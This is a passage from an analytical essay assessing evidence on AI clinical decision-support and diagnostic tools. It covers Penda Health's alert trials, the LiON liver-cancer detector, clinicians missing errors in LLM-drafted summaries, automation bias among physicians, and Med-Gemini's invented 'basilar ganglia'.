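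After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the tool group and only 9% of those in the other group. But an estimate that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. NPR reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures but noted that it was not statistically significant. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

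A panel again judged that officers with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But the tool didn't clearly help officers find common conditions that patients may not have come in about. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those they assessed without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

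The trial may have understated what the tool can do. It started four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have used the tool and learned from it. Among officers with the tool in the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they had learned to avoid common mistakes. The trial also added no incentives to act on the alerts.

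### False alarms, misses and ignored alerts

The 2025 study provides unusual data on how well the alerts matched physicians' judgements. Korom and colleagues grouped the rated visits by the colour of the tool's last response, including responses that the comparison group never saw. The table shows the share of visits in each group in which physicians found an error.

| Part of the visit | Last response red | Last response yellow | Last response green |
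|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours gave some indication of errors in the history, diagnosis and treatment, but not in the tests. Even for diagnosis, the physicians found an error in one in five green visits and none in more than half of the red ones. The red figure may overstate the tool's false-alarm rate, because officers who had the tool had already fixed some of the problems it flagged correctly, and the alerts they left alone may have been wrong more often.

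In the trial, a panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Safe advice can still waste time, such as a recommendation to recheck a healthy baby. Njeri told NPR that the recommendations were rarely wrong but she found only about half of them helpful.

Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Officers had ignored only 232 alerts, so counting only ignored alerts would miss at least 484 of the unjustified decisions, about two thirds, in which officers had fully or partly followed the advice.

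Two deaths in the 2025 study show that a correct warning can fail to help. A young adult in the comparison group died after a visit for chest pain with a fast heart rate. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs, but it ran silently in this group, so the officer did not see them. In the other group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the tool had recommended oxygen. This was early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

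In three other safety reports, the tool itself fell short. It didn't suggest a safer alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, prevent a misdiagnosed ulcer in a child, or help when an officer missed a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium. Of the three, the missed test is most like the clinic note with an HbA1c of 71%, because the result was in plain view and nobody acted on it.

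Alerts also take time. Korom and colleagues found that the officer's part of a typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Three extra minutes per patient is a lot in a clinic where staff see five or six patients an hour. The later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may shrink as officers get used to the tool.

### Overlooked liver lesions

In a second deployment, an AI system served as an additional reader alongside radiologists in routine care. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, developed the system, LiON, to look for liver cancer on CT scans taken with contrast dye. They trained it on 6,443 patients and tested it on past scans from 22,251 more before deploying it.

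In the routine-care trial of 10,333 patients, radiologists working with LiON found 51 overlooked liver lesions, 15 of them malignant, and amended 37 reports (Yesil, 2026, *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors*). That is one additional cancer for about every 690 patients.

LiON was good at telling scans with cancer from scans without it, with an area under the curve of 0.952. The report doesn't give the number of false alarms, which could still be large. If 5% of scans without cancer set off an alert, radiologists would have had to check around 500 false alarms to find the 15 cancers. The trial also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the lesions radiologists would have found later anyway, or whether finding them earlier helped patients live longer.

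LiON is a good remedy for some forms of inattentional blindness because it searches the liver even when the radiologist is focused on something else. But it looks for a defined target, and these results give no evidence that it would report a breast mass at the edge of the same scan.

### Do clinicians catch the model's errors?

Models also write drafts for clinicians to check, and these drafts can contain many errors. In Kornblith (2025), *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, GPT-4, now an old model, summarised 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries, 33% were free of errors, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something relevant. Most of the errors had little potential for harm.

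A more recent trial tested whether clinicians correct such drafts before signing them. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a paediatric emergency department randomised children's discharge documents to a standard template or a draft from an open-weight model. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%).

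The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The result also resembles the experiment with altered radiology reports, in which far more physicians marked the line from *Doctor Who* than the misplaced eye examination. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is still a real medical term where one belongs. If "MS" becomes "multiple sclerosis" in the notes of a patient with mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, the sentence still reads normally. Reviewers judged none of the errors in the discharge trial's final records to be seriously consequential, so these misses may have done little harm.

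Penda's 2024 tool made the same kind of mistake. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an audit that Agweyu also led, covers 1,469 patient records. Physicians found invented information in 3.4% of them, most often wrongly expanded acronyms or drug names. They judged a recommendation from the model actively harmful in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, however, the tool fully removed a risk that was in the officer's original notes. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases, so they did not accept everything the model suggested.

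Penda's staff had earlier reviewed 100 cases from the same early version of the tool and found no harmful advice. At the audit's rate, they would have found about eight. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, which is a good reason not to rely on a clinic's own review of its tool.

Training clinicians about AI may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group error-free advice and inserted serious errors into the other group's advice. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, reports diagnostic scores of 90% for the first group and 76% for the second.

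The 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of good advice, because no group worked without ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how often physicians caught errors. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. All the physicians had taken the training course, so the trial can't support Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference. It shows only that the course didn't fully protect them.

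### The "basilar ganglia"

Experts can also miss a model's errors when they have plenty of time. Google's 2024 paper on Med-Gemini, a medical version of its general model Gemini, included a head CT report written by the model, which mentioned an old infarct (an area of dead tissue) in the "left basilar ganglia". No such structure exists. The phrase combines the names of the basal ganglia, which are clusters of cells deep in the brain, and the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. The researchers who wrote the paper missed the error, and the neurologist Bryan Moore later pointed it out to Google.

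Google said that "basilar" is a common mistranscription of "basal" and that the model had learned it from its training data. If so, medical training caused the error. A model trained to predict radiology reports also learns their mistakes, and this one sounds like an expert's phrase. Google also said that the meaning of the report was unchanged. Many radiologists would guess what it meant, but a reader who thought of the basilar artery could look for the damage in the wrong part of the brain. We can't tell from one phrase how often medical models make such errors, or whether a general model would have avoided this one.

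### Useful checks and specialised training

The Penda studies show that a model can be a useful checker without medical fine-tuning. Korom and colleagues put the local knowledge in the prompt, and they think that adapting a tool to a clinic may not require a specialised model. But they didn't test a medically fine-tuned model, which might have caught more errors or raised fewer false alarms.

LiON shows that training a model for a single task can produce a useful second reader. Domain fine-tuning is instead meant to give a general model broad medical ability, so LiON's success is little evidence that a model such as MedGemma would detect what a radiologist missed.

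Much of the effect at Penda also depended on when and how often alerts appeared, and whether officers acted on them. Officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts in the trial, which would limit the benefit of even a model that caught many more errors. Newer general models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so they could probably improve the alerts without medical fine-tuning.

Penda's silent mode would be a good way to test specialised training in a real clinic. Researchers could send the same notes to MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B and record both models' alerts without showing them to anyone. Physicians could then judge the notes without seeing the alerts, and comparing their judgments with the alerts would give each model's hit rate and false-alarm rate on naturally occurring errors. These physicians would need clearer definitions of an error than the 2025 panel had, because disagreements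 among them could easily hide a small difference in d′ between the models.
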